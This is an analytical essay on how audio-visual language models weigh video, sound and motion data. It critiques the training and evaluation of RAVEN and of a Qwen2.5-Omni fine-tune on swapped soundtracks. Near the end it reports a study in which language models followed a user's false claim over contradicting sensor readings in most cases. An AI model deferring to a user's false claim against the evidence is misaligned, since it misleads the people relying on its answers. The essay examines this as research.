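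Of the tokens Qwen2.5-Omni used to describe sounds, 66.06% were also Qwen2.5-VL's first choice, and 85.36% were among Qwen2.5-VL's top three. InternOmni, built directly on the image model InternVL, matched InternVL's first choice for 70.62% of these tokens. In the helicopter clip, Qwen2.5-VL also predicted the helicopter, but it gave low ranks to the words for the child speaking, which Qwen2.5-Omni had correctly identified from the soundtrack.

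These percentages probably overstate how much the models rely on the picture, because they include matched clips, where a correct description of the sound is often predictable from the picture. The image-only model also received the earlier words of the description, which make the following words easier to guess. A resemblance between two finished models also can't show what caused it. Retraining LAVCap on different captions changed its bias towards sound, which is more direct evidence that training matters.

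## What does a perturbed training example teach?

If models favor video partly because of how they were trained, different training might reduce that preference. When trainers fine-tune a model on perturbed inputs, they choose how to alter each recording and which answer to treat as correct afterwards. The choice of answer matters as much as the alteration, because a clip that shows a swinging bell but plays a barking dog can teach a model to rely on either the video or the audio, depending on which answer is marked correct.

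### The objective

A training example consists of the streams x, a question q and the original answer y. For each example, the trainer draws a perturbation π from a distribution P, which usually leaves some examples intact. A labelling rule g then sets the target answer. Training searches for the weights θ that minimise the average loss:

min over θ of E[ L( f_θ(π(x), q), g(x, q, y, π) ) ]

Here f_θ(π(x), q) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible answers given the disturbed streams and the question, E is the average over examples and perturbations, and L is the loss. For language models, L is usually the negative logarithm of the target answer's probability, so the loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

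If identical inputs have different targets, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the targets. For example, if the bell-and-dog clip is labeled "church bell" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, the model minimizes the loss by giving these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The examples therefore teach it to predict the label that the trainers' procedure produces, which may not be the answer a user needs.

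### Earlier work on missing and noisy sensors

Training on perturbed inputs is older than audio-visual language models. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) used modality dropout in *ModDrop*, removing whole modalities at random during training. Their system recognised Italian conversational gestures from video of the hands, the positions of the body's joints and, in one version, speech. They wanted to stop the network from learning accidental correlations between modalities and to keep it working when one was missing.

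The researchers used modality dropout, which set each modality to zero with a probability of 10% during training and kept the gesture label. Each training step therefore covered one combination of modalities. Adding up the losses for every combination would have been ideal, but K modalities have 2ᴷ combinations. With all the inputs present, accuracy was almost the same with modality dropout (96.81%) as without it (96.77%). When the joint positions were missing, accuracy was 92.82% with modality dropout and 38.41% without it. When the researchers added heavy noise instead of removing a modality, the gains were at most one percentage point, partly because the network trained without modality dropout was already right at least 93% of the time.

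Neverova and colleagues show that, in a simplified one-layer network, modality dropout favors weights that make correlated modalities push the output in the same direction. Each modality can then support the answer alone, which helps when another is missing. But this doesn't train the network to determine which to rely on when two modalities support different answers.

*On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) uses a small linear model to explain why clean data can't determine which source a system relies on. The target is y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃. The first source contains z₁ and z₃, and the second contains z₂ and z₃. The model can use z₃ from the first source with weight g₁ and from the second with weight g₂, and it makes no errors on clean data as long as g₁ + g₂ = β₃. Clips whose streams agree have the same problem, because either stream supports the right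 answer.

Noise makes the division matter. Kim and Ghosh disturb one source at a time, keep the target y, and minimise the largest of the resulting losses:

max over i of L( y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + εᵢ, …, xₙ) )

Suppose β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 4, and the noise has variance σ². Training with noise on both sources at once gives g₁ = g₂ = 2. The expected squared error is 5σ² when noise affects only the first source and 13σ² when it affects only the second. Minimising the larger of these two errors instead gives g₁ = 3 and g₂ = 1, with an error of 10σ² in both cases. The clean data are the same in both versions, so the difference in how much the model relies on each source comes only from the choice of disturbance.

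Kim and Ghosh alternate between clean and corrupted samples to preserve performance on clean data. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) keeps a third of the examples clean in its experiments on recognising activities and identifying drivers. In some of these experiments, the same sensors fail in every corrupted example, and in others the failures vary. If the same sensors always fail, a model can cope by always ignoring them, but if the failures vary, it must identify from each input which sensors to ignore.

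Modality dropout also became common in navigation and driving. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) reports that the technique made a navigation system less dependent on any particular subset of sensors. *CramNet* (2022) combines a camera with radar and drops one with probability 0.2, but never both, because no input would then be left to support the label. *MambaFusion* (2026), another vehicle system, drops modalities with probability 0.15. It keeps 87.9% of its overall detection score when the cameras fail and 79.7% when the lidar, a laser range sensor, fails.

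Keeping the original label makes sense in all these systems because the label describes something in the world, such as the position of another car, and switching off a camera doesn't change that. A stream of zeros is also easy to recognise as missing input. But a swapped soundtrack can sound as clean as the original, and if the question is about the soundtrack itself, the swap can change the correct answer.

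### Three ways to label the bell and the dog

The table shows the targets for the bell-and-dog clip under three labelling rules.

| Labelling rule | Target when asked about the sound | Target when asked about the picture | What the rule rewards on this clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original label | "Church bell" | "Church bell" | Answering from the picture |
| Follow the queried stream | "Dog" | "Church bell" | Using the question to choose a stream |
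| Report the conflict | "No match" or "cannot tell" | "No match" or "cannot tell" | Comparing the streams |

Keeping the original label is the easiest rule to apply, because the trainer doesn't need to know what the replacement contains. Biswas and colleagues appear to use it for RAVEN, since their published algorithm changes only the streams, not the question or answer. For a question about the sound of the bell-and-dog clip, this rule rewards the model for answering from the picture, which is visual dominance. If the trainer had replaced the picture instead, the rule would reward answering a question about the picture from the sound.

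Chen and colleagues label each example according to the queried stream, so they also need a label for the replacement. This is easy when every clip contains one labelled event and the question is only which class of sound it contains, but harder with a question such as "How many times does the bell ring?", which presupposes a bell and has no straightforward answer if the new soundtrack contains only barking.

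A model can follow this rule without comparing the streams, since it can answer every question about the sound without using the picture. The rule also doesn't define the answer when the queried stream is empty. Chen and colleagues included no examples with a missing stream and no "None of the above" labels in training. Their retrained model chose that option for 90.27% of questions about black frames but never for questions about silence, so its behaviour in one untrained case did not predict its behaviour in the other.

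A model must compare its inputs to report a conflict, but using that report as the target answer to the two questions in the table would teach the model not to give answers it can get from the audio or video. The training set also needs enough aligned clips, or the model can succeed by reporting a conflict every time. Even with a balanced set, the model might learn to detect traces of editing, such as an abrupt change in background hiss, instead of the mismatch itself.

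Trainers can use different rules for different questions. The target could be "dog" for the question about the sound, "no match" for a question about whether the streams belong together, and "cannot tell" for a question about which single event the clip records. The model would then have to use the question to decide which streams to use and whether to compare them.

A separate target can also train part of a model to select the reliable input. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) describes a vehicle system with three decoders and a router that chooses among them. During the router's training, the researchers drop the camera input in a third of cases and the lidar input in another third. The router's target is the decoder that the failure doesn't affect, so the target changes with the perturbation. An answer label indicates which input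 is reliable only indirectly, through whichever input supports that answer.

### A toy case with two equally informative streams

A simplified calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows how much the labelling rule matters. Suppose each recording contains one event, and either the picture or the sound alone is enough to identify it. The trainer replaces each stream independently with probability r, always using a clip of a different event. The replacements are as clean as the originals, and the question gives no clue to the original event. The last two columns of the table show which streams support the target when the question is about the sound.

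| What the trainer replaces | Probability | Probability if r = 0.2 | Support for the original label | Support for the queried-stream label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 − r)² | 64% | Picture and sound | Picture and sound |
| Only the audio | r(1 − r) | 16% | Picture | Sound |
| Only the video | r(1 − r) | 16% | Sound | Sound |
| Both | r² | 4% | Neither | Sound |

With original labels, a model that sees a bell and hears a dog can't tell whether the trainer added barking to a clip of a bell or a picture of a bell to a clip of a dog. Both have probability r(1 − r), so the disagreement favours neither stream. When the streams disagree, the chance that the picture supports the label is

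r(1 − r) / [2r(1 − r) + r²] = (1 − r) / (2 − r)

The chance for the sound is the same. If r = 0.2, each stream supports the label in 44% of disagreements, and neither does in the remaining 11%. Over all the examples, a model that always follows the picture is right 80% of the time, and so is one that always follows the sound.

The loss is lowest when the model divides its probability equally between "church bell" and "dog" (apart from the small share for other events). Training could therefore make a visually dominant model less confident in the picture, but it can't teach the model which stream is right. A short round of fine-tuning may not reach the lowest loss, so some of the model's original preference for the picture may remain.

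With queried-stream labels, a model that follows the sound when asked about the sound is always right, even if the trainer has replaced both streams. A model that follows the picture when asked about the sound is right only when the streams agree, which is 64% of the time if r = 0.2. The training therefore rewards using the question to choose the stream.

The tie under original labels depends on equal replacement rates. If the trainer replaces the audio with probability rₐ and the video with probability rᵥ, the odds that the picture rather than the sound supports the label are rₐ(1 − rᵥ) to rᵥ(1 − rₐ). With rates of 0.4 for audio and 0.1 for video, these odds are six to one. The model would learn to prefer the picture, simply because the trainer had damaged the sound more often. This preference would be useful only if the sound is also the less reliable stream in use. (The published algorithm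 for RAVEN uses equal rates for audio and video.)

Keeping the original label teaches a model more when the model can recognise the damage. It can often detect loud noise or reversed speech, and learn to rely on the other stream. A third stream can also help, because if motion data identify the event too and the trainer replaces only one of the three streams, the other two still support the original label. However, motion data rarely identify an event as clearly as the sound of a bell does, so they will help with some questions more than others.

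### Training the model to guess

The toy case assumes that both streams contain the answer, but many questions depend on only one. Suppose the question is "What colour is the bell?" and the original answer is "green". If the trainer replaces the picture with footage of a dog and keeps the label, nothing in the clip supports "green". The model can reduce its loss only by learning which colours are common for bells in the training set. Training on this label also discourages the model from abstaining, because any probability it gives to "cannot tell" can't go to "green".

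If r = 0.2, the trainer replaces the picture in one in five questions of this kind, which trains the model to guess. The others remain answerable from the picture, including those in which the trainer has replaced only the sound, which usefully teach the model to ignore a distractor. Original labels can therefore reward following the queried stream, provided that the question depends on that stream alone.

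### When the question identifies the original recording

The toy case may leave out an important clue. Questions are usually about the original recording, so their wording may reveal which stream belongs to it. For example, "What is making the bell move?" fits a picture of a bell better than a soundtrack of barking, and a model could learn to rely on the stream that fits. If the wording identified the original stream in half of the clips with one replaced stream, a model could be right on 75% of those clips instead of 50%.

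The objection applies to some of RAVEN's training questions more than others. Biswas and colleagues used language models to write the questions in their AVS-QA dataset from descriptions of the picture, sound and motion data. They prohibited phrases that name the source, such as "according to the audio description", and instructed the language model to try the other modalities if one couldn't be used to answer a question. Some questions therefore don't indicate a particular modality.

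But a question can identify the original recording without naming a modality. One example question in the instructions asks whether a person is cutting a particular object, and a replacement video is unlikely to show that object. Another asks what the person is probably doing, which could fit almost any replacement that shows a person. With original labels, the model can learn to use the wording of the first question to resolve a conflict, but the second leaves it with the same tie as in the toy case.

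Even where the clue works, the model learns to rely on the stream that agrees with the question, which isn't always the reliable one. If a user mistakenly asks about a dog in an intact recording of a bell with faint barking in the background, the model could focus on the barking instead of the bell. It could also become worse at catching false premises, because it would treat agreement with the question as evidence that a stream is genuine.

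## How does RAVEN train on perturbed video, audio and motion data, and what does that achieve?

RAVEN answers questions about recordings that contain video, audio and motion data. Biswas and colleagues used two methods to help it handle conflicts between these streams. A module weighs each part of the recording by its relevance to the question, and a final round of fine-tuning trains the model on perturbed recordings, apparently with the original answers as targets. RAVEN scores well on perturbed inputs, but some of its published results contradict others, and it already had about three-quarters of its lead over older models before the final round.

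### Weighing tokens by the question

RAVEN has 8.5 billion parameters, most of them in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the language model that generates its answers. Separate encoders turn each recording into 1,352 video tokens, 1,496 audio tokens and 120 motion tokens, each a vector of 3,584 numbers. Many audio-visual language models put all these tokens into one sequence with the question, but RAVEN first passes them through QuART (query-aligned representation of tokens), a module that gives every token a weight and averages the tokens using those weights.

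QuART works in two steps. First, the question's tokens attend to the recording's tokens, which produces a summary M of what the question draws from the recording. QuART then multiplies M by a trained matrix Wᴿ to get a score for every token, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

α = softmax(MWᴿ), C = Σ αⱼZⱼ

Here Zⱼ is the vector of token j, αⱼ is its weight, and C is the weighted average that the language model uses to write the answer. Suppose a recording had only three tokens, one each for video, audio and motion. If a question about the picture gave them scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights would be 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If a question about the sound gave them scores of 0, 2 and 0, the audio token would have the weight of 0.79 instead.

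The second step is there because a distractor can attract a lot of attention without being relevant. Biswas and colleagues give the example of asking whether someone put an object down gently. The sound of the impact and the deceleration in the motion data help answer the question, while the picture may mislead.

The matrix Wᴿ has one column for each position in the token sequence, so a token's score depends on its position and on M, and its content affects the score only through M. QuART can easily learn that certain questions need audio, but detecting that a soundtrack comes from another recording is harder because M must first encode the mismatch.

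The evidence that QuART beats the alternatives is weak. QuART's accuracy was 69.8% on MUSIC-AVQA and 57.6% on ActivityNet-QA, a set of open-ended questions about videos. With plain attention weights instead of the matrix Wᴿ, accuracy was 23.6% and 12.1%. But four older models that receive only video score between 26.5% and 45.5% on ActivityNet-QA, so the plain-attention version may have had a problem besides the lack of Wᴿ.

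The paper also reports a comparison with Q-Former, a widely used module that condenses visual or audio input into a small number of tokens. The scores listed for Q-Former on all five benchmarks are identical to Video-LLaMA's in the paper's main results. Video-LLaMA is a separate system with a 13-billion-parameter language model and different training data, so the comparison seems to be between two complete models and can't show how RAVEN would perform with a Q-Former in place of QuART.

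### Three stages of training

Stage I trains RAVEN to connect each kind of input to language, using about 13 million videos, images, sounds and motion recordings with captions or similar text. This stage trains one modality at a time and adjusts only that modality's projection.

Stage II introduces questions. It uses 403,000 question-answer pairs from five datasets: AVQA, AVSD, MUSIC-AVQA, AVSSD and the team's own AVS-QA. The researchers train QuART from scratch and adapt the language model with LoRA at rank 256. (Their table of settings gives a rank of 4,256, but that exceeds the 3,584 entries in each token, so it is probably a misprint.)

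Stage III continues training on 510,000 pairs from the same five datasets, this time with perturbed streams. It also adds a regulariser, an extra loss term that acts on QuART's weights. The whole training took about 120 hours on four A100 graphics processors.

The paper gives two accounts of when QuART's weights take effect. According to one passage, the language model receives all tokens unweighted until Stage III. But the description of Stage II says the module learns to weigh tokens during that stage. If the first account is right, Stage III introduces both the weights and the perturbations, so a gain from Stage III could come from either.

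### Questions written from descriptions

AVS-QA contains about 300,000 question-answer pairs on first-person recordings from two existing collections, Ego4D and EPIC-Kitchens-100. Biswas and colleagues produced it almost entirely by machine. One model captioned the video frames, another listed the visible objects and their positions, and a third transcribed speech and named sounds. For the motion data, a program calculated statistics such as mean and skewness over 15-second windows. A language model then used all of this, along with a human description of the activity, to generate 387,000 questions with answers.

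A second model checked that the recording supported each question. For example, a question about movement needed visible activity in the motion data, such as a spike in variance. This step removed 12.14% of the pairs. Five language models then rated the rest for qualities such as answerability and relevance, which removed about 40,000 more. The team reserved 58,000 pairs for testing, taken from different recording sessions than the training pairs.

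The prompts for writing the questions contain only text descriptions of the recording. If the audio model mistook a running tap for frying, the mistake could become the "correct" answer, and a model that identified the tap would be marked wrong.

Two people rated a random sample of 300 pairs against the recordings. Of these, 81% got high ratings from both and 12% from neither. Biswas and colleagues conclude that machine and human judgements agree closely, because the language models had rejected almost the same share, 11.76%. But similar totals don't show that people and models would reject the same pairs. If the sample came from the finished dataset, as the description suggests, the language models had accepted the 12% that neither person rated highly.

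### What the algorithm disturbs

The published algorithm treats each stream separately. It randomly determines whether to consider a change and, if so, picks one option from a list that also includes "no perturbation". The table shows the resulting probabilities if all choices are equally likely.

| Stream | Noise or jitter | Reversed in time | Replaced from another recording | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
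| Video | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Audio | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Motion data | 1/6 | – | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The algorithm therefore alters audio and video with a probability of 3/8 each, and motion data with a probability of 1/3. All three streams stay intact in 26% of examples (5/8 × 5/8 × 2/3). At least one stream comes from another recording in 36% of examples (1 − 7/8 × 7/8 × 5/6).

In most of those cases, 31% of all examples, the algorithm replaces only one stream, so the other two can still support the original answer. But the four older training sets contain no motion data, so replacing one stream leaves only one original stream. Because the answer stays the same, training can then reward RAVEN for following the wrong stream or for guessing.

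The paper's main text describes a milder procedure, which jitters the video, drops frames from it or reverses it, adds random noise to the motion data, and replaces only the audio. It's therefore unclear whether RAVEN's training included contradictory video or only degraded video.

Neither description includes a completely silent soundtrack or a stream that runs a few seconds late. The second omission is surprising because Biswas and colleagues name sensor data arriving out of sync among the problems RAVEN should handle.

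### A regulariser with the wrong sign

The regulariser in Stage III should make QuART concentrate on a few relevant tokens and give the rest almost no weight. The researchers add this term to the loss, multiplied by a factor λ:

Σ αⱼ log αⱼ

Training minimises the loss, so it favours weights that make this sum most negative. For four tokens, the sum is about −0.17 with concentrated weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and about −1.39 with equal weights of 0.25. The term as printed therefore pushes QuART to spread its attention evenly, which is the opposite of its stated purpose. A minus sign in front of the sum would correct this. The team has released its code, which should show whether the mistake is only in the paper or also affected the training.

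The sign may hardly matter, because the researchers set λ to 0.001. For 2,968 tokens, the sum lies between 0 and −8.0, so the regulariser can change the loss by at most 0.008 for one set of weights. Raising a correct token's probability from 0.900 to 0.907 changes the loss by about the same amount.

The reported effect is very large by comparison. The researchers repeated Stage III with different values of λ and compared average AVS-QA scores, which run from 0 to 1. The average was 0.35 without the regulariser, 0.30 with λ = 1, 0.63 with λ = 0.1, 0.72 with λ = 0.01 and 0.78 with λ = 0.001.

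Either sign would explain the poor result with λ = 1. With the printed sign, a strong regulariser would make the token weights nearly equal, so video would get about 46% of the total weight, audio 50% and motion data 4%, whatever the question. With the sign reversed, it would put nearly all the weight on a single token.

The result without the regulariser is harder to explain. The run with λ = 0 lost more than half the score of the run with λ = 0.001, even though the score otherwise improves steadily as λ shrinks. Even a weak regulariser can sometimes keep training stable, but the two runs may also have differed in some other way, such as whether QuART's weights were active. The λ = 0 run may also have been unlucky, since the researchers report only one result for each setting.

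### Results on disturbed recordings

Biswas and colleagues tested RAVEN before and after Stage III on perturbed versions of AVS-QA and four public benchmarks: AVSD, MUSIC-AVQA, MSVD-QA and ActivityNet-QA. The table shows these results alongside the scores on intact recordings. Its second column gives the best result among six older models for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best older model, disturbed | Stage II, intact | Stage II, disturbed | Stage III, intact | Stage III, disturbed |
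|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVSD | 43.2% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| MUSIC-AVQA | 44.7% | 57.7% | 63.7% | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| MSVD-QA | 52.1% | 63.9% | 66.4% | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| ActivityNet-QA | 31.9% | 51.2% | 52.6% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| AVS-QA | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Stage III raised scores on disturbed inputs by 3.0 to 6.4 points on the public benchmarks and from 0.68 to 0.75 on AVS-QA. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points on MSVD-QA and 4.6 points on ActivityNet-QA, even though neither is among the five datasets used for training in Stages II and III.

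The Stage II results can't all be right if they come from the same model. After Stage II, RAVEN scored higher on disturbed recordings than on intact ones on all five benchmarks, by 0.19 on AVS-QA. The scores for intact recordings come from the comparison of training settings, where the inputs were almost certainly intact because the final row is identical to RAVEN's main results. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The two sets of scores may come from different versions of the model, or one set may be wrong.

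#### Almost no loss from disturbance

After Stage III, the disturbances lowered RAVEN's scores on the public benchmarks by at most 0.6 points. On MSVD-QA, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%. If the test followed the published algorithm, one video in eight was replaced with an unrelated clip. RAVEN must then have answered about 69% of the questions about those videos correctly without receiving the right video, or more if noise and reversal also lowered its accuracy. That's hard to believe for questions about what a video shows, unless most of the answers can be guessed from the wording.

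A likelier explanation is that the test followed the milder procedure, in which the video is jerky, incomplete or reversed but is always the correct clip. Many questions in these benchmarks don't depend on the order of frames. In *FreeVA*, Wu (2024) gave an image model with no video training a single frame from each clip, and the model scored 68.9% on MSVD-QA and 51.5% on ActivityNet-QA. A model that can answer from one frame loses nothing when the frames are reversed. On this reading, the public benchmarks mostly measure tolerance of degraded video, and perhaps of irrelevant sound, and barely test how a model handles a picture and a soundtrack that support different answers.

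The older models lost a lot of accuracy. AVicuna, the strongest of them on intact MSVD-QA clips, fell from 70.2% to 51.7%. Heavy noise could have caused the drop, and RAVEN had trained on the same kind of noise.

Video-LLaMA's accuracy on ActivityNet-QA doubled from 12.4% on intact clips to 25.3% on disturbed ones, which makes no sense as an effect of the disturbance. Biswas and colleagues don't mark the first figure as their own reproduction, so the two tests may have used different settings or a different grader. Subtracting one table from the other is therefore a poor way to measure how much accuracy the older models lost.

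#### The 50.23% headline

According to the paper's abstract, RAVEN outperforms earlier systems by 50.23% when the inputs are corrupted. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but the figure exactly matches RAVEN's average relative gain in accuracy over the best older model, calculated from the published scores. The gains are 27% on AVSD, 55% on MUSIC-AVQA, 40% on MSVD-QA and 79% on ActivityNet-QA. RAVEN's average lead is 20.6 percentage points.

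RAVEN had most of this lead before it trained on perturbed recordings in Stage III. After Stage II it was 15.7 points ahead, or 38.7% by the same calculation. Stage III added the other 4.9 points.

The headline figure of 50.23% also looks larger beside other gains in the abstract because it is calculated differently, by dividing RAVEN's lead by the older model's score. The abstract's 8.0% gain for third-person video on intact clips matches the ActivityNet-QA result only if RAVEN's 4.6-point lead is divided by its own score. Dividing by the older model's score would give 8.7%. Dividing by RAVEN's score in both cases would lower the headline figure to 32%.

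The paper's introduction gives a third figure for Stage III, an average improvement of 26.87%. On perturbed inputs, the relative gains range from 6% to 10%.

### What can the perturbations take credit for?

Besides perturbing the recordings, Stage III added the regulariser and trained the model on another 510,000 examples, about a quarter more than in Stage II. More training on the same kinds of questions usually raises scores, with or without noise. A proper control would repeat Stage III with the same examples and regulariser but keep all streams intact, and the paper includes no such run.

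The published comparisons suggest that extra training matters. Stage III raised accuracy on the four public benchmarks by 6.4 to 12.1 points on intact recordings, and by less on disturbed recordings in every case. On AVS-QA, the gain was 0.29 with intact streams and 0.07 with disturbed ones. Training that works by making a model robust should help most when the inputs are disturbed. The contradictory Stage II scores make this comparison uncertain, but the reported gains fit a general improvement better than a specific defence against mismatch.

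Training on disturbed inputs can improve performance on clean ones. *OmniSenMo* (2026) describes a model that estimates human movement and answers questions about it from several sensors, including radar and Wi-Fi signals. During training, the researchers hid some sensors and the model learned to recover the missing data, which improved its answers even when every sensor was available. But this model had an explicit training target for the hidden data, while RAVEN's only target is the answer to the question.

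Without the regulariser, however, Stage III left RAVEN worse than Stage II on all six benchmarks in that comparison, with AVS-QA falling from 0.49 to 0.35. Taken at face value, this means that training on the perturbed recordings did harm, and that a regulariser too small to change the loss by more than 0.008 reversed that harm and produced all of the gain. It's more plausible that the runs differed in some other way, but the result doesn't support crediting the perturbations with the gain.

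#### The same faults in training and testing

The paper describes one set of perturbations for both training and robustness testing. During Stage III, RAVEN could learn how Gaussian noise or reversed speech affects its tokens and give those tokens less weight. This is useful if microphones in use fail in the same way. But testing on the same perturbations doesn't show how RAVEN would handle a fault absent from its training, such as sound that lags two seconds behind the picture. A test could check this by leaving one kind of perturbation, such as reversal, out of training and then measuring accuracy on it.

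The older models had no such preparation, because Biswas and colleagues used the published versions without further training. This gives RAVEN an advantage in the comparison. It has a second advantage on AVS-QA because it was already familiar with the style of the questions.

#### Grading by GPT-3.5

A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, grades RAVEN's answers. It receives the question, the correct answer and RAVEN's answer, but not the recording. It returns a yes-or-no verdict and two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well RAVEN's answer matches the correct one and one for coherence, meaning how soundly it answers the question.

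The AVS-QA average combines accuracy, coherence and completeness, so a fluent wrong answer can earn some credit. On disturbed inputs, Stage III raised accuracy alone from 0.64 to 0.71, about as much as it raised the average, so coherence doesn't explain the gain.

The grader's version is a bigger problem for comparisons between papers. Wu found that scores on MSVD-QA and ActivityNet-QA depend heavily on which version of GPT-3.5 grades the answers, and the default version has changed over time. For this reason, *SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5* (2025) advises against direct comparison with scores from an older or unknown version. Biswas and colleagues don't specify which version they used. This matters for their main results on intact clips, where most of the older models' scores appear to come from earlier publications. On these clips, RAVEN leads AVicuna by 2.0 to 4.6 points on four of the five benchmarks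 with scores for both, and by 20.2 points on MUSIC-AVQA.

It matters less when comparing Stage II with Stage III, provided the same grader marked both. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024), three versions of GPT-3.5 gave clearly different scores to the same models but ranked them in the same order by average accuracy.

### Do the motion data help?

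On intact AVS-QA recordings, RAVEN scored 0.56 with video alone, 0.67 with video and sound, and 0.78 with motion data added. The rise from 0.67 to 0.78 is the 16.4% gain from sensor data that the researchers report. Accuracy alone rose from 0.61 to 0.73 when motion data was added.

The language model that wrote the questions had read the motion statistics, so the questions were bound to favour the motion data to some extent. The checking step also kept a balance between questions that need one modality and questions that need several. The result shows that RAVEN can use motion data to answer questions designed partly around that data. Neither this result nor the public benchmarks, which have no motion data, can show how much such data would help with questions that people ask of their own accord.

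*How You Move Your Head Tells What You Do* (2021) provides independent evidence that motion data contain information that existing representations of video don't fully capture. In the study, a network learned to tell whether a video from a head-worn camera and a head-motion recording belonged together. The network did better when the researchers also adjusted its video component than when they left it unchanged, whatever that component had learned beforehand.

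Some of RAVEN's published examples show plausible uses of motion data. In one, a pot is on a stove, and RAVEN is asked whether the user is actively cooking or stirring. It can't tell from video and audio alone. With motion data that shows almost no movement, RAVEN correctly concludes that the user isn't stirring.

Other examples go beyond what motion data can support. RAVEN interprets a sudden spike as an arm reaching for soap, and continuous fluctuations beside a bicycle as someone adjusting the tyre pressure. If the sensor is in a head-worn camera, as is common in first-person recordings, it registers arm movements only indirectly. Many other movements would produce the same fluctuations, so these details probably come from the video or from general knowledge.

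Biswas and colleagues illustrate one failure, on a question about whether someone was washing dishes or putting a bowl in the sink. RAVEN wrongly infers dishwashing from the sink, the bowl and the sound of water. Even with motion data added, it keeps the wrong answer and treats movement that doesn't fit washing as further support for it.

#### Motion data that contradict another stream

The researchers report no separate score for RAVEN on motion data that conflict with the video or sound. They give one combined score for disturbed AVS-QA recordings, in which all three streams can change at once. That score, 0.75, is higher than the 0.67 RAVEN achieved with intact video and sound but no motion data, so the disturbed test presumably included motion data, which helped more than all the disturbances hurt. The researchers ran the older models without motion data on intact recordings. If they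 did the same on disturbed recordings, part of RAVEN's lead over those models on AVS-QA may come from the additional stream.

Earlier work mostly deals with noisy or missing motion data. *Sensor-Augmented Egocentric-Video Captioning with Dynamic Modal Attention* (2021) describes a captioning model that, much like QuART, uses attention to determine whether video or motion sensors should get more weight at a given moment. The recordings came from a kitchen, where an electromagnetic cooker added noise to the sensor data. *Masked Video and Body-worn IMU Autoencoder for Egocentric Action Recognition* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests action recognition when some of the sensors on the wearer's limbs are missing or the video is poor. In both cases the difficulty is weak evidence, rather than a clean stream that points to a wrong answer.

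The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) concludes that researchers can now align motion data with video but still need models that adapt to the situation, for example by relying on the motion sensor when the camera image is blurred.

The closest test of contradictory motion data sets the data against text. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) gave language models numerical sensor readings together with a false claim by the user. For instance, a smartwatch records movements typical of walking while the user claims to be sitting at a desk. The researchers tested four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on 576 conflicts from four datasets. When recognising activities, the models followed the user's claim in 88.8% to 100% of cases, and larger models did no better. The models relied more on the sensors when the evidence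 came in a form easier to interpret than raw numbers.

The researchers then weakened the influence of the user's claim by adjusting the models' internal layers as they answered. Accuracy on activities rose from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%, but guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. With the bias towards the user removed, the models still seem to have little ability to interpret the readings, much as some audio-visual models fail to identify sounds even with a black screen.

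RAVEN may avoid this weakness because it processes motion data with an encoder trained on such signals rather than reading them as text. A direct test would be to take AVS-QA questions that RAVEN answers correctly from the motion data alone and pair those data with video and sound from a different activity. Comparing RAVEN's accuracy on these clips before and after Stage III would show whether training on perturbed recordings had taught it to rely on the sensor when the other streams conflict with it.

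## Does training on swapped soundtracks teach a model which stream to trust?

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on clips with swapped soundtracks, and its accuracy on sound questions about misaligned clips rose from 25.16% to 79.79%. Much of this gain seems to come from learning to name sounds, because accuracy also rose steeply on clips without any conflict. The model also got better at ignoring the picture, but that improvement depended on the wording of the prompt, and the model did not get better at noticing when picture and sound don't match.

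### The training examples

The researchers began with 1,207 aligned clips from AudioSet's training set, covering 58 classes. They then paired each clip's soundtrack with the video from ten clips of other classes, so a dog's bark might play over video of a bell or a train. This produced 12,070 misaligned clips, for a total of 13,277 including the originals.

Every clip has two questions, one about the picture and one about the sound, for a total of about 26,000 question-answer pairs. The sound question is "Which class best describes the audio content of this video?", followed by the list of classes. The correct answer always follows the stream named in the question, so the model never has to work out which stream is reliable. The training therefore can't teach it how to answer when a user asks what happened in a clip and the picture and sound support different answers.

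Only one in eleven of these clips is aligned, so a model trained on them could learn that the right sound almost never fits the picture. To prevent this, the researchers repeated each aligned clip ten times, so that half of the training clips were aligned. A model that always answered from the picture would then get half of the sound questions right, and its errors on the other half would push it to use the soundtrack.

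The team trained LoRA matrices of rank 8 for five passes through the data and kept the original weights frozen. According to the main text, these matrices were attached to all the linear layers in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model, but the table of settings and the project page list only the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The difference matters for explaining the result, because adapting only the query and value matrices could change where the model attends and what it passes on, but not the feed-forward layers that process this information afterwards.

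### Better at naming sounds or better at ignoring the picture?

The table shows the percentage of MMA-Bench clips for which the model named the original class or, for misaligned clips, the class in the queried stream.

| Clip | Picture question, before | Picture question, after | Sound question, before | Sound question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 76.68 | 94.68 | 46.60 | 88.14 |
| Misaligned | 58.72 | 94.37 | 25.16 | 79.79 |
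| Silent soundtrack | 71.49 | 95.30 | 54.39 | 16.17 |
| Black frames | 45.28 | 8.51 | 33.74 | 82.52 |

On sound questions, accuracy rose by 54.6 points for misaligned clips and by 41.5 points for aligned clips, where the picture already supported the right answer. It rose by 48.8 points with black frames, where there was no picture to ignore. The model had become much better at the basic task of classifying sounds.

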